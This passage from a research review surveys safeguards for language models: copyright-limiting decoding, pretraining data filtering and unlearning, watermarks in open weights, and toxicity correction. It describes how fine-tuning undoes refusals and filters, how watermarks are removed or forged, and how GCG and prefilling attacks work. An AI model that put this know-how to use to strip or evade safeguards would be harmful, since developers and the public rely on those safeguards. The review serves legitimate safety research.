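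Taking the minimum over all possible answers is impractical for long texts, so a second algorithm draws answers from an ordinary model trained on all the data. It discards any answer that this model makes more than 2^k times as likely as either half-data model does. If half of the answers pass, the guarantee is k + 1 bits.

### Staying close to a licensed model

Later methods apply the idea token by token. CP-Fuse (Abad and colleagues, 2025) balances two models trained on separate copyrighted data. TokenSwap (Prashant and colleagues, 2025) takes the probabilities of common words from a small model and those of all other words from a large one.

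*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) uses a safe model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. At each token, the method finds the distribution closest to a stronger model's that stays within a KL allowance of the safe model's. It does this by taking a weighted average of the two models' logits, recalculating the weight each time. Unused allowance carries over to later tokens. If the prompt looks memorised, because the stronger model assigns some of its words a much higher probability than the safe model does, the method starts with a deficit in its allowance and relies on the safe model at first.

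The overall guarantee is weaker than it may sound. Suppose the allowance is 1 nat per token for 200 tokens, and the safe model gives each token of a novel a probability of about 8 percent. A limit of 200 nats on the total KL divergence would by itself permit verbatim copying of all 200 tokens in about 40 percent of answers. The token-by-token limit is much stricter. Even if the strong model is certain of the next token, this limit caps that token's probability at about 65 percent, so 20 such tokens in a row would appear in about one in 5,500 answers. Unused allowance carries over, so the cap loosens after stretches where the models agree.

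He and colleagues tested the method on passages from 16 copyrighted novels, with Llama 3.1 70B as the strong model and their own TinyComma 1.8B as the safe one. They averaged six measures of copied text, then looked for settings that closed at least 75 percent of the gap in copying between the strong model and the safe one. The table gives the best quality each method reached with such settings. Factual accuracy is the share of correct claims in biographies, and a language model scored fluency from 1 to 5.

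| Method | Factual accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Safe model alone | 0.09 | 3.0 |
| CP-Fuse | 0.20 | 3.2 |
| MemFree | 0.37 | 3.2 |
| TokenSwap | 0.44 | 3.8 |
| Anchored Decoding | 0.53 | 4.0 |

Anchored Decoding also came first in the other five pairs of models, using a version that works on bytes when the two vocabularies differ. In the pair above, it slowed generation by only about 10 percent. The low score for CP-Fuse is weak evidence against that method, which is designed for two equally capable models. The 75 percent threshold still allows a good deal of copying, and the guarantee is meaningful only if the safe model is free of copyrighted text.

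### Does the bound match the law?

Cohen (2025) proves in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that models built to be near access-free can still recite their training data. Suppose the first model in the earlier example stores each book under a summary of its ideas, which copyright doesn't protect, and recites the book when given the summary. For that prompt, it gives the passage a probability of 1, while the second model gives it one in a billion. The smaller of the two models' probabilities is one in a billion for the passage and zero for everything else, so after renormalising, the combined model recites the passage every time. The theorem still holds, but k for this prompt is about 30 bits, which permits a probability of 1.

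Fixing k in advance doesn't stop a model from revealing its training data, because the guarantee covers only one answer at a time. Cohen describes a model that encodes each bit of its training data as a slight bias in a coin flip. With k at 0.1, the favoured side comes up 53.6 percent of the time, and about 2,000 flips reveal the bit with 99.9 percent reliability, so a user could recover the whole dataset by asking enough times.

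These models are contrived, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may be useful in many natural settings. But Cohen also reports some practical evidence of weakness, from an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi on an image generator with this kind of protection. Repeating a prompt and keeping the closest match raised the success rate from 0.4 to 13.6 percent with an image's original caption, and from 8.5 to 77.4 percent with specially written prompts. Their implementation of the protection differed from the published algorithm, so the algorithm's guarantee doesn't strictly apply to it.

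Cohen also discusses other objections from legal scholars. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann point out that a defendant who copied a work can't escape liability by showing that the same text could have come from elsewhere. Cohen agrees, and says the bound is valuable because it makes similar output rare. Elkin-Koren and colleagues argue that such definitions are too strict, because they restrict the use of ideas, public-domain works and fair quotation, and too lenient when many documents contain the same protected passage. Cohen replies that a definition stricter than the law can still be useful as a sufficient condition, but one that is too lenient fails. Vyas and colleagues leave open whether courts will accept their approach.

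Near access-freeness and its successors are an even worse fit for privacy than for copyright. Copyright protects a particular expression, so leaking a few bits rarely matters, as Vyas and colleagues note. But a 1-bit bound lets a model raise the probability of "yes" from 50 to 100 percent, which is enough to disclose whether someone has a disease. Differential privacy is a better choice for personal data, provided the information occurs in very few records.

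Cohen also offers an alternative for copyright, based on what a user would have done with a model that had never seen the work. If that user would have copied with a probability of at most β, the aim is to keep the real probability below a chosen κ. Cohen proves that differentially private training achieves this when no copyrighted expression occurs in more than one record. Leaving out two small terms,

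κ ≈ e^ε · N · β

where N is the number of copyrighted works that the data draw on. With an ε of 5 and 200,000 works, a user who accepts a 10 percent risk needs a β of about three in a billion. (Cohen gives one in a million, apparently without the factor e^ε.) Cohen guesses that a careful person could achieve between one in a million and one in a billion, but nobody can check this, including the user.

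Cohen considers it hopeless to clean a pretraining corpus to this standard, but thinks it is feasible, though expensive, to clean the tens of thousands of documents used in fine-tuning. Cohen also proposes that if copying happens anyway, the model's provider should pay when the copied work appeared too often in the training data. Experts could determine that by searching the data, without reconstructing what the user intended.

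## Which safeguards last when others hold the weights?

A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up control over how other people run it. Steering vectors, logit bonuses, masks and scorers are software around the weights, so anyone who runs a copy can leave them out. They may do so without meaning to, because standard programs for running models use ordinary sampling by default. The developer can't recall published copies, and the only safeguards certain to come with them are those in the weights.

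Safeguards built into the weights can be undone too, because anyone who has the weights can keep training the model. A safeguard's tamper resistance is the amount of further training needed to undo it. This depends heavily on whether the safeguard hides an ability the model has or kept the model from acquiring it.

### Suppressed or never learned

Most safeguards in the weights suppress something the model has already learned. Refusal training teaches it to decline questions it could answer. Unlearning methods are meant to disable the knowledge itself. One of them, RMU, trains the model so that its activations on text about the unwanted subject point in a random direction, while its activations on other text change little.

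Further training tends to restore suppressed knowledge quickly. *Deep Ignorance* cites several studies in which a few hundred training steps or fewer undid safeguards of this kind (a step is one update of the weights on a batch of text). It also quotes an explanation from Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" and leaves the underlying abilities intact.

Data filtering leaves much less knowledge of a subject in the weights for an adversary to recover. The adversary has to teach the model the subject, which takes suitable text as well as computing time.

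### Filtering out knowledge about biological threats

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested the filtering of pretraining data on models with 6.9 billion parameters. They used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the unwanted subject, then searched the training corpus for those terms. About 92 percent of pretraining documents contained fewer than two of the terms and were kept without further checks. In the full pipeline, a classifier trained on some 198,000 labelled documents determined which of the rest to discard.

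The stricter of their two filters skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist flagged, which was 8.4 percent of documents in pretraining and 9.4 percent in midtraining. The milder filter used the classifier in midtraining and removed 5.0 percent of documents there. Running the classifier took less than 1 percent as much computation as training a model. Every model trained on 550 billion tokens, so those given filtered data trained on a little of their text twice.

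The team tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that experts consider harmless in itself but a reasonable proxy for knowledge about biological weapons. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a second test that never shows the options and compares the probabilities the model gives to each answer. On this test, the filtered models scored at about chance. The team saw no decline in unrelated abilities.

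They then trained the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subject, over some 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted tampering better than models with post-training safeguards in all but one comparison, and the team puts the improvement at more than tenfold. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles soon disabled the best post-training safeguard, but it did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the subject. Ordinary users often fine-tune models for their own purposes, so they could remove a post-training safeguard by accident.

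The resistance is modest in absolute terms. The 305 million tokens are about 0.06 percent of what the models saw in training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing time if a suitable dataset were available. O'Brien and colleagues accept that computation is cheap but expect the data to be the harder part, noting that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. That figure somewhat overstates the obstacle, because an adversary would not need the test questions, but actually dangerous text may be harder to assemble than a harmless proxy for it.

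### When the prompt supplies the missing knowledge

A filtered model can still use information in its prompt. When the team wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. In practice, a search tool could supply such text, although someone with a search tool could also read the results without the model's help. The ability to use supplied text can be useful when a model stays on its developer's servers, because the developer could connect a specialist database for trusted users only.

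Circuit breaking, a post-training method, helps with this weakness. It trains small added matrices to leave the model's activations alone on harmless text, but to push them at right angles to their original direction on text about the unwanted subject. This scrambles the information that later layers would use, so the model handles the subject badly even when the prompt contains the answer. Circuit-broken models did resist the questions that came with abstracts.

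Circuit breaking fails after a little further training, while filtering still works; filtering fails when the prompt supplies the information, but circuit breaking still works. Models with both did best across the individual tests, but no defence the team tried, including the combination, withstood several kinds of attack at once. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls filtering one of the most durable defences available but advises developers not to rely on it alone.

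The team also tried teaching the model falsehoods by adding documents rewritten to contain incorrect biology to the midtraining data. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better.

### How durability changes with scale

Rathi and Radford found that the kind of filter strongly affects how much training it takes to restore the removed ability. They trained their models on medical papers until each predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model pretrained with medical tokens removed needed 13 times as many training tokens to catch up as one treated with RMU. The factor was 3 for loss masking and 1.5 for document filtering.

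Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, ask whether a developer can do better by training against the subject during pretraining. They removed the documents with the most medical content, a fifth of the corpus by tokens, and trained on the rest. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step on some of the removed documents that changed the weights to make that text less likely. They applied RMU to models whose training documents had already been filtered. The table shows how many thousand tokens of medical papers each model then had to train on to match an unfiltered model's loss on such papers.

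| Parameters | Document filtering | With RMU | Token filtering | With suppression in pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130 | 170 | 160 | 390 |
| 224 million | 120 | 170 | 180 | 470 |
| 521 million | 120 | 160 | 180 | 1,580 |
| 1,030 million | 100 | 150 | 230 | 2,090 |

The largest model with suppression needed about 20 times as much text as the one with filtering alone. It paid little for this in general ability, and its loss on biology questions rose less than the token-filtered model's did. (Glarou and Jaggi changed the settings for the largest size, so the last row isn't strictly comparable with the others.)

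The first column is more worrying because a filtered model with a billion parameters caught up after 100,000 tokens, the length of one book, while the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood 305 million. The difference in measures probably explains much of the gap. A model can lower its loss on medical papers by learning their vocabulary and phrasing, which takes far less text than learning the facts needed to answer exam questions. The same caution applies to the factor of 20. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the training to about 16 million tokens and tested the models on medical questions, the suppressed model matched the token-filtered one but remained behind the model with document filtering alone.

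Maiwald and colleagues studied data filtering in protein language models, which learn to fill in hidden amino acids in protein sequences, much as text models learn to predict words. Developers usually publish the weights of these models, which someone could misuse to help design pathogens. The team removed viral proteins from the training data for one such model, ESM-2, and trained versions with 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

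Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. In a test of predicting how mutations change a protein's function, moving from the smallest model to the largest improved filtered models only 36 percent as much as unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99 percent as much on other proteins. Recovery also cost more for larger models. Matching the unfiltered model's predictions of viral sequences took about $15 of computing time at 650 million parameters and $47 to $79 at 3 billion. These are still small sums, and most of the sequences are public. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is moderately effective but not durable against someone with modest resources and the relevant data. They see some promise in controlling access to the data, because their models predicted a viral family well only if they had trained on that family.

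The evidence conflicts on whether filtering will protect much larger models. In the protein models, the share of the original training needed for recovery grew with size, but Rathi and Radford found that it shrank in text models. Part of the disagreement arises because this share depends on how much original training each model received. Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same number of tokens, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more text. The models in *DETER* also trained on more text as they grew, and by this measure even suppression weakened with scale. The tokens needed to undo it fell from about 0.017 percent of pretraining in the smallest model to 0.010 percent in the largest, although the absolute number rose fivefold. The absolute number is more useful for judging a safeguard because it measures how much training an adversary must do. Nobody has published it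 for a filtered text model anywhere near the size of the best open ones, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists both data curation and tamper-resistant training among the field's unsolved problems.

### What developers disclose

Rathi and Radford report that most leading developers use basic data filtering as part of their safety work, and cite documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues add Anthropic to the list and report that none of the statements they found gives precise details of what the developer removed, how, how much, or how anyone checked that the filter had worked. The statements concern harmful content, which can include abuse and pornography as well as weapons, and a reader can't tell from them whether a developer dropped a few websites or 9 percent of the corpus.

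Rathi and Radford describe a 2025 experiment in which Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used document filtering to effectively suppress abilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The experiment shows that the company has studied the method, but not that it trains its released models this way.

Developers of biological models have been more specific. Maiwald and colleagues note that the training data for Evo 2, a genome model, exclude viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The data for the protein model ESM3-open exclude a large set of viral proteins.

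### Watermarks in the decoder and in the weights

A watermark is a statistical pattern that lets a detector recognise a model's text. Developers can put the same watermark in the decoder or in the weights, so it is useful for comparing the two approaches.

One common watermarking scheme, known as KGW after its inventors, is a form of logit patching. Before each token, the decoder uses a secret key and the previous token to pick a quarter of the vocabulary as a "green list", then adds a bonus to the logits of the tokens on it. If green tokens had 25 percent of the probability, a bonus of 2 raises their share to 71 percent. Someone who doesn't know the lists would use about 50 green tokens in a 200-token text, give or take 6, so a text with 100 almost certainly carries the watermark. Once the weights are published, new text carries the watermark only if users choose to run that decoder.

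Gu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, put the watermark into the weights by training a copy of Llama 2 7B to match the token distributions that the original produced with a watermarking decoder. The copy then produced watermarked text under ordinary sampling. Its mark was weaker than the decoder's but still easy to detect, at least when the green list depended on one previous token. The model learned the pattern poorly when the list depended on two. Further training on normal text removed the mark.

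The same technique allows forgery. Gu and colleagues trained a less cautious model on watermarked answers from a chat model, and many of its harmful answers then carried the chat model's watermark. They conclude that a watermark can help show that a machine wrote a text, but shouldn't be used to blame a particular model for it.

Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, tested whether learned watermarks survive the changes that users commonly make to a model. The table shows the percentage of watermarked texts detected at a threshold that wrongly flags 5 percent of unmarked texts. The first watermark in the table, KGW, is trained into the model using Gu and colleagues' method. GaussMark adds slight random noise to some of the weights. Unremovable stores fixed random logit bonuses in an extra layer, which a user can delete despite the watermark's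 name.

| Change to the model | Trained-in KGW | GaussMark | Unremovable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 99 | 98 |
| Weights stored in 4 bits (NF4) | 98 | 97 | 99 |
| Half the weights set to zero (Wanda) | 100 | 97 | not tested |
| Equal merge with the unmarked model | 50 | 68 | 93 |
| 500 steps of training on web text | 35 | 48 | 24 |
| 2,500 steps of training on web text | 22 | 29 | 23 |

Each figure comes from only 100 texts, so small differences mean little, but the pattern is clear. The watermark survives compression, which is meant to preserve the model's outputs, but fades with training on ordinary text, which pulls the token distribution back towards that of ordinary text. A learned watermark is more fragile than a data filter in that training on almost any general text will wear it away, whereas relearning a filtered subject takes text about that subject.

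Training the watermark in for longer helps somewhat. In experiments with a GPT-2 model, Gloaguen and colleagues used about 9 billion tokens instead of 40 million, more than 200 times as much data. After 2,500 steps of further training on mathematics, the detector still found 91 to 96 percent of watermarked texts, compared with 66 percent when the watermark had been trained in on the smaller amount. After 2,500 steps on web text, the extra data made only a small difference, with 79 to 84 percent detected compared with 73 percent.

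Two methods from 2026 improve on this without solving it. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) writes the logit bonuses into the matrix that turns the final activation into logits. The altered matrix picks among several green lists based on the meaning of the text so far, so a paraphrase tends to get the same list. The watermark needs no special decoder, survived compression, and faded more slowly than competing watermarks during further training on web text. After the model was fine-tuned on instructions, and with false alarms limited to 1 percent, the detector still found every marked news text but only 70 percent of marked answers to instructions. The developer must also keep the original matrix secret, since anyone with both versions could subtract one from the other. The method therefore can't protect a model whose unmarked weights are already public.

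*Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026) addresses merging, in which users average the weights of several models to combine their skills. At every training step, the researchers blend the model with its unmarked original in random proportions and train the blend to produce marked text. This raised detection after one common kind of merge by an average of 25 percentage points. Fine-tuning a marked model on German or mathematics still cut detection from about 98 percent to between 15 and 25 percent on that subject, and to between 28 and 40 percent elsewhere. Scharff and colleagues credit another method, PRO, with better durability against fine-tuning, but say that watermarks in open models generally remain fragile. If a detector finds no watermark, that is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote the text, since it may have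 come from an open model that someone had fine-tuned for an unrelated purpose.

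## Does removing harmful text make later correction easier or harder?

Most developers correct a model after pretraining by fine-tuning or steering it, so the value of filtering its training data depends on how the model behaves after those corrections. A model trained on little abusive text produces less of it, but may also recognise abuse less well, which could make the model harder to correct. The best-studied case is toxicity, which covers insults, threats, obscenity and attacks on groups of people.

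### Clean text against decoding in 2020

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) compared the two kinds of intervention directly on a small GPT-2 model. They scored sentences from web pages with Perspective API, a widely used classifier that estimates the probability that a text is toxic. They then took 100,000 sentences, 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, and cut each one in half. GPT-2 continued each first half 25 times, and the team recorded how often at least one of the 25 continuations scored 0.5 or higher.

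For the training-data intervention, they trained GPT-2 further on non-toxic web documents. In a variant, they began each document with a tag marking it as toxic or non-toxic. They also tried three methods that leave the weights unchanged: adding fixed logit bonuses to tokens associated with non-toxic text, blocking a list of swear words and slurs, and PPLM, which uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's activations as it generates text. The table shows the percentage of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation.

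| Method | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 unchanged | 88 | 48 |
| Further training on clean text | 59 | 23 |
| Further training with tags | 84 | 44 |
| Logit bonuses | 80 | 39 |
| Masking swear words and slurs | 81 | 43 |
| PPLM | 49 | 17 |

Masking had little effect because a sentence can be toxic without containing any word on the list. The tags had even less effect, though Korbak and colleagues later found that tags work much better when they are used from the start of pretraining.

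PPLM's 49 percent looks best, but Gehman and colleagues drew only ten continuations per prompt for it because each took 14 seconds, compared with 0.2 seconds for plain GPT-2. Fewer draws mean fewer chances of a toxic continuation. If all toxic prompts were equally risky, the 59 percent for further training would fall to about 30 percent with ten draws. Real prompts vary in risk, so the true figure lies between 30 and 59 percent, and PPLM could be better or worse than further training. It is safer to conclude that further training on clean text clearly beat the faster decoding methods and may have matched PPLM.

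Researchers still use these prompts, but steering has improved. *GAPS* (2026) describes a method that gates individual dimensions of the activations. It compares steering methods at equal toxicity, which is fairer than comparing them at equal strength. At a given toxicity, the gated versions kept clearly more of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3's accuracy on MMLU's exam questions than other steering methods did. In a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, all the methods kept about the same accuracy.

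### What a toxicity filter costs

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, instead filtered the text before pretraining. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on versions of C4 without the documents that scored above a chosen Perspective threshold. They measured how often each model wrote toxic text and, after fine-tuning it on labelled examples, how well it recognised such text. The changes below are in percent, relative to the model trained on all of C4.

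| Filter | Text kept | Toxic generation | Toxicity recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the least toxic documents | 92 | +15.6 | +1.4 |
| Remove scores above 0.7 | 86 | −23.8 | −1.6 |
| Remove scores above 0.5 | 76 | −35.0 | −1.8 |
| Remove scores above 0.3 | 61 | −52.1 | −5.2 |

Models trained on filtered data were worse at recognising harmful text, even after fine-tuning on labelled examples. The loss was small for moderate filters. Under the strictest filter, most of the loss was on DynaHate, a set of examples that people wrote to fool classifiers. The score on one DynaHate round fell from 84.2 to 75.6, while the score on Toxigen, a set of statements about minority groups, fell from 91.1 to 90.2.

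The strictest filter also lowered scores on ordinary question answering by an average of 2.7 percent. Longpre and colleagues suggest that the models may have had less text to learn from, but that can't be the whole explanation, because a separate filter for text quality removed 54 percent of the corpus and slightly raised the average. The quality filter also made toxic generation about 10 percent worse, possibly because books score high for quality but contain a lot of profanity and sexual content.

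The team used Perspective both to select the documents and to score the generated text, so the falls in toxic generation may be somewhat overstated. They also did not try to detoxify any of these models, so their results show that filtered models recognise toxicity slightly less well, but not that this makes them harder to correct.

### Adding 4chan to the training data

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested that next step in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They suspected that a model trained on very little toxic text represents toxicity along a direction that overlaps with those of unrelated concepts. Steering against toxicity would then also disturb those other concepts.

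Their measure of overlap, which they call entanglement, is the largest absolute cosine similarity between a feature's direction and that of any other feature. If one feature has the direction (1, 0) and its nearest neighbour has (0.6, 0.8), the entanglement is 0.6, and moving an activation 5 units along the first direction also moves it 3 units along the second. Some overlap is unavoidable when a model has more features than dimensions. For N features in M dimensions, the largest entanglement is at least

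√((N − M) / ((N − 1) · M))

The team trained tiny transformers with four dimensions on sequences containing 12 features, for which this minimum is 0.43. They made one group of four features rarer than the rest. As they added more data on the rare group, its entanglement fell sharply towards the other features' level of about 0.8.

For a more realistic test, they trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. They trained every version on the same amount of C4, about 20 billion tokens, and added different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, so that it made up between 0 and 25 percent of the total. They trained two models on each mixture. The additions left general ability almost unchanged. When they checked this with equal numbers of training tokens, MMLU scores stayed between 31 and 33 percent.

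In these larger models, the team trained a linear probe on each of the 384 attention heads to tell toxic from harmless Toxigen statements, but did not measure entanglement. Average accuracy was about 0.9 percentage points higher in the model trained with 25 percent 4chan text than in the one trained with none. The difference is small, but more heads reached unusually high accuracy, which matters because the team steers only the 30 best heads. Toxicity therefore became easier to detect, but the probe results do not establish that its direction overlapped less with other directions, which the explanation requires.

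### Comparing the corrected models

Li and colleagues then used inference-time intervention at three strengths to steer the models away from toxicity. They also tried a prompt asking for respectful text, supervised fine-tuning on general instructions, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. They gave the models 3,000 prompts each from Toxigen and RealToxicityPrompts (RTP below) and used Perspective to score the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 100. To check general quality, they measured cross-entropy loss on web text, where lower is better. The table compares the clean model with the one whose training text was 10 percent 4chan.

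| Correction | Clean: Toxigen | Clean: RTP | Clean: loss | 10% 4chan: Toxigen | 10% 4chan: RTP | 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
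| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 28.0 | 2.68 | 37.6 | 25.8 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

Without correction, the 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model. With any of the corrections, it was less toxic than the clean model given the same correction. This advantage peaked at around 10 percent 4chan text. With larger shares, toxicity under steering rose again but stayed below the clean model's.

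Two further baselines label the training text instead of changing its mixture. One adds a toxicity score to each sentence, and the other adds a statement that the text is or isn't toxic. They lowered toxicity to 22.0 and 19.0 on Toxigen, respectively, but only to 28.3 and 30.1 on RTP, with losses of 2.71 and 2.73. Weak steering of the 4chan model gave lower toxicity on both tests and a lower loss than either method.

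Comparing the two models at equal steering strength is unfair because the same setting did more damage to the 4chan model. Strong steering raised its loss by 0.61, compared with 0.28 for the clean model. This brought the 4chan model's loss to 3.23, a perplexity of about 25, which is nearly twice the unsteered clean model's 13.5. Its very low toxicity scores therefore came with much worse prediction of ordinary text.

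The 4chan model's advantage is smaller when the models are compared at equal loss. With weak steering, it scored 16.3 on Toxigen and 20.1 on RTP, while the clean model with its strongest steering scored 19.8 and 13.3 (lower is better). Interpolating between the clean model's steering strengths gives the 4chan model a lead on Toxigen of about 18 points at a loss of 2.65 and about 13 points at 2.85. On RTP, the lead is about 4 points at 2.65 and almost nothing at 2.85. The team trained its probes on Toxigen statements, which may explain part of the larger gain there if the steering directions also came from those probes.

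The DPO results are better evidence for the paper's claim. DPO barely changed the clean model's RTP score but cut the 4chan model's to 13.0, at nearly the same loss. Strong steering brought the clean model's score about as low but did much more damage. With supervised fine-tuning, including the 4chan text improved the score by only 2 points, so the benefit depends heavily on the method of correction. DPO trains a model on contrasts between answers, which may be easier to learn if the model already represents the difference well.

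The evidence from deliberate attacks is less convincing. The team used GCG, which searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply with a harmful request. With strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46 percent of 200 prompts in the clean model and 38.5 percent in the 4chan model. That gap could easily arise by chance, and the steered 4chan model also had a loss of 3.23.

### Refusing a subject the model never read about

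Rathi and Radford found that one form of filtering medicine out of the training data made it easier to teach a model to refuse medical questions, contrary to what the evidence above might suggest. They fine-tuned their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to give a one-sentence refusal to common health questions and a normal answer to ordinary instructions. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to count refusals on new examples of both, and repeated the training with three random seeds.

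Removing medical tokens from the pretraining data made the model refuse health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary instructions. Loss masking led to slightly fewer correct refusals than no filtering. Document filtering did worst, because the model refused ordinary instructions almost as often as health questions. Results were broadly similar when the models were trained to refuse with a single token instead of a sentence, except that document filtering then caused few wrong refusals.

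The benefit therefore comes from removing tokens, not from filtering in general. Rathi and Radford suggest that the model learns the easy distinction between words it has been trained on and words it hasn't. The differences between the methods fit this account. With loss masking, the model still uses medical words as context, so they are more familiar to it. Document filtering leaves many medical words in the corpus. The document classifier flagged only 18 percent of documents, and only about 23 percent contained no medical tokens, so most of the unflagged documents must have contained some.

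A further test supports the same explanation. Linear probes could tell medical from non-medical tokens almost as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered one, and the gap narrowed as models grew. But in 61-million-parameter models, token filtering made probes substantially less accurate at distinguishing neurology papers from infectious disease papers. A filtered model can thus learn to refuse medicine as a whole, but it would probably struggle to answer questions about one branch while refusing questions about another.

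### Other tests in 2025 and 2026

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) noted that harmful pretraining data sometimes improves a model's safety and sometimes worsens it. Later experiments have not settled when each happens.

*Safety Pretraining* reports a result in line with the 4chan experiment. Attacks succeeded more often against a model pretrained only on the safest text than against one pretrained on everything, after both were fine-tuned on harmless mathematics problems, which can weaken refusals. Adding unsafe passages that a language model had rewritten in a careful, explanatory way substantially lowered the success rate. Similarly, the model that Tice and colleagues trained on stories of misaligned AI was less misaligned after post-training than their unfiltered one.

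In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues re-tested filtered models from *Safety Pretraining*. The filtered models were not consistently better than unfiltered ones at resisting fine-tuning attacks, and prompts containing a few examples of bad behaviour could still mislead them. These results are evidence against relying on such a filter for protection, but weaker evidence that the filter does harm.

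Text about safety may also help without any extra abuse in the corpus. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares a late stage of pretraining on 500 million tokens of safety text with one on the same amount of web text. After the same post-training, the models given safety text lost less of their refusal behaviour. Their erosion score on unsafe prompts from the XSTest benchmark was 35.7, compared with 51.2 for web text. A single pass through the 219 million distinct tokens of safety text worked nearly as well. Sam and colleagues found a benefit from introducing safety data within the first fifth of pretraining, when they tested models after fine-tuning on mathematics. The two results don't conflict, because safety data can help at both stages.

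*IF-GUIDE* (2025) challenges the 4chan result more directly. It estimates how much individual training tokens contribute to toxic output and suppresses the effect of the worst ones during training. This cut toxicity by up to a factor of ten compared with ordinary training, and by up to a factor of three compared with methods such as DPO. A developer who wants a less toxic model may therefore not need to add toxic text and then correct the model. But these figures are best cases, and they don't measure how well the models responded to further correction.

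### Why medicine and toxicity give different results

Model size probably doesn't explain the difference between the two main experiments, since the Olmo models had about 1 billion parameters and the medical models 1.8 billion. But both are small by current standards, and the results may not hold in much larger models, which can learn a concept from far fewer examples.

O'Brien and colleagues propose in *Deep Ignorance* that filtering works better on knowledge than on propensities. Knowledge of a dangerous procedure is precise and comes from few documents, so a filter can keep it out. A propensity, such as rudeness or a readiness to comply with harmful requests, needs no special knowledge because a model can produce it from ordinary words. The model may also have to understand the behavior to avoid it. This distinction fits the evidence that filtering had a durable effect on biology but disappointing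 results for toxicity.

But a model can also learn harmful knowledge from harmless text. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an artificial world of drugs and outcomes. A statement such as "drug B leads to heart failure" counted as harmless, since patients need to know about side effects. Naming a drug in answer to a request to cause heart failure counted as harmful. The researchers pretrained models with 135 million parameters on different versions of the data and taught them to refuse harmful requests. They then attacked the models, either by supplying the first word of an answer or by fine-tuning on harmless data.

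| Pretraining data | Attack with a supplied opening (%) | Attack after fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful statements removed | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| Harmful statements rewritten as warnings | 43.0 | 62.0 |
| Safety verdicts added after filtering | 7.6 | 2.2 |

The filtered model's training data contained no harmful statements, but the model could still infer the answer by reversing harmless ones. Removing every mention of a harmful outcome cut the success rate of both attacks to nearly zero, but it also lowered accuracy on legitimate questions from 73 to 54 percent.

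Rewriting harmful text did worse than removing it here, although rewriting worked well in *Safety Pretraining*. This is probably because a warning still contains the harmful information. A careful tone can change how a model discusses dangerous subjects, but it doesn't keep the model from learning which drug causes heart failure.

The last row comes from a method that inserts a short verdict, such as "Safe" or "Unsafe: Violent", after each passage of text. It kept accuracy on legitimate questions at 75 percent. The same team also pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of real web text with these verdicts. That model resisted attacks better than both a standard model and the released model from *Safety Pretraining*. The comparison with the *Safety Pretraining* model does not isolate the effect of the verdicts, because the two models also differed in their other training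 data.

The unit of filtering also matters. In the medical experiment, document filtering damaged later refusal training, while token removal improved it. Longpre and colleagues filtered whole documents, and the clean corpus in Li and colleagues' 4chan experiment was C4, which its makers had also filtered by document. Some of the apparent difference between medicine and toxicity may therefore come from filtering documents instead of tokens. Li and colleagues also added a concentrated source of abuse to a clean corpus, rather than comparing the same corpus before and after filtering. 4chan has a distinctive style, so the model may have learned a direction for that style, which steering could then easily suppress. Toxic passages scattered through ordinary web pages might not have the same effect.

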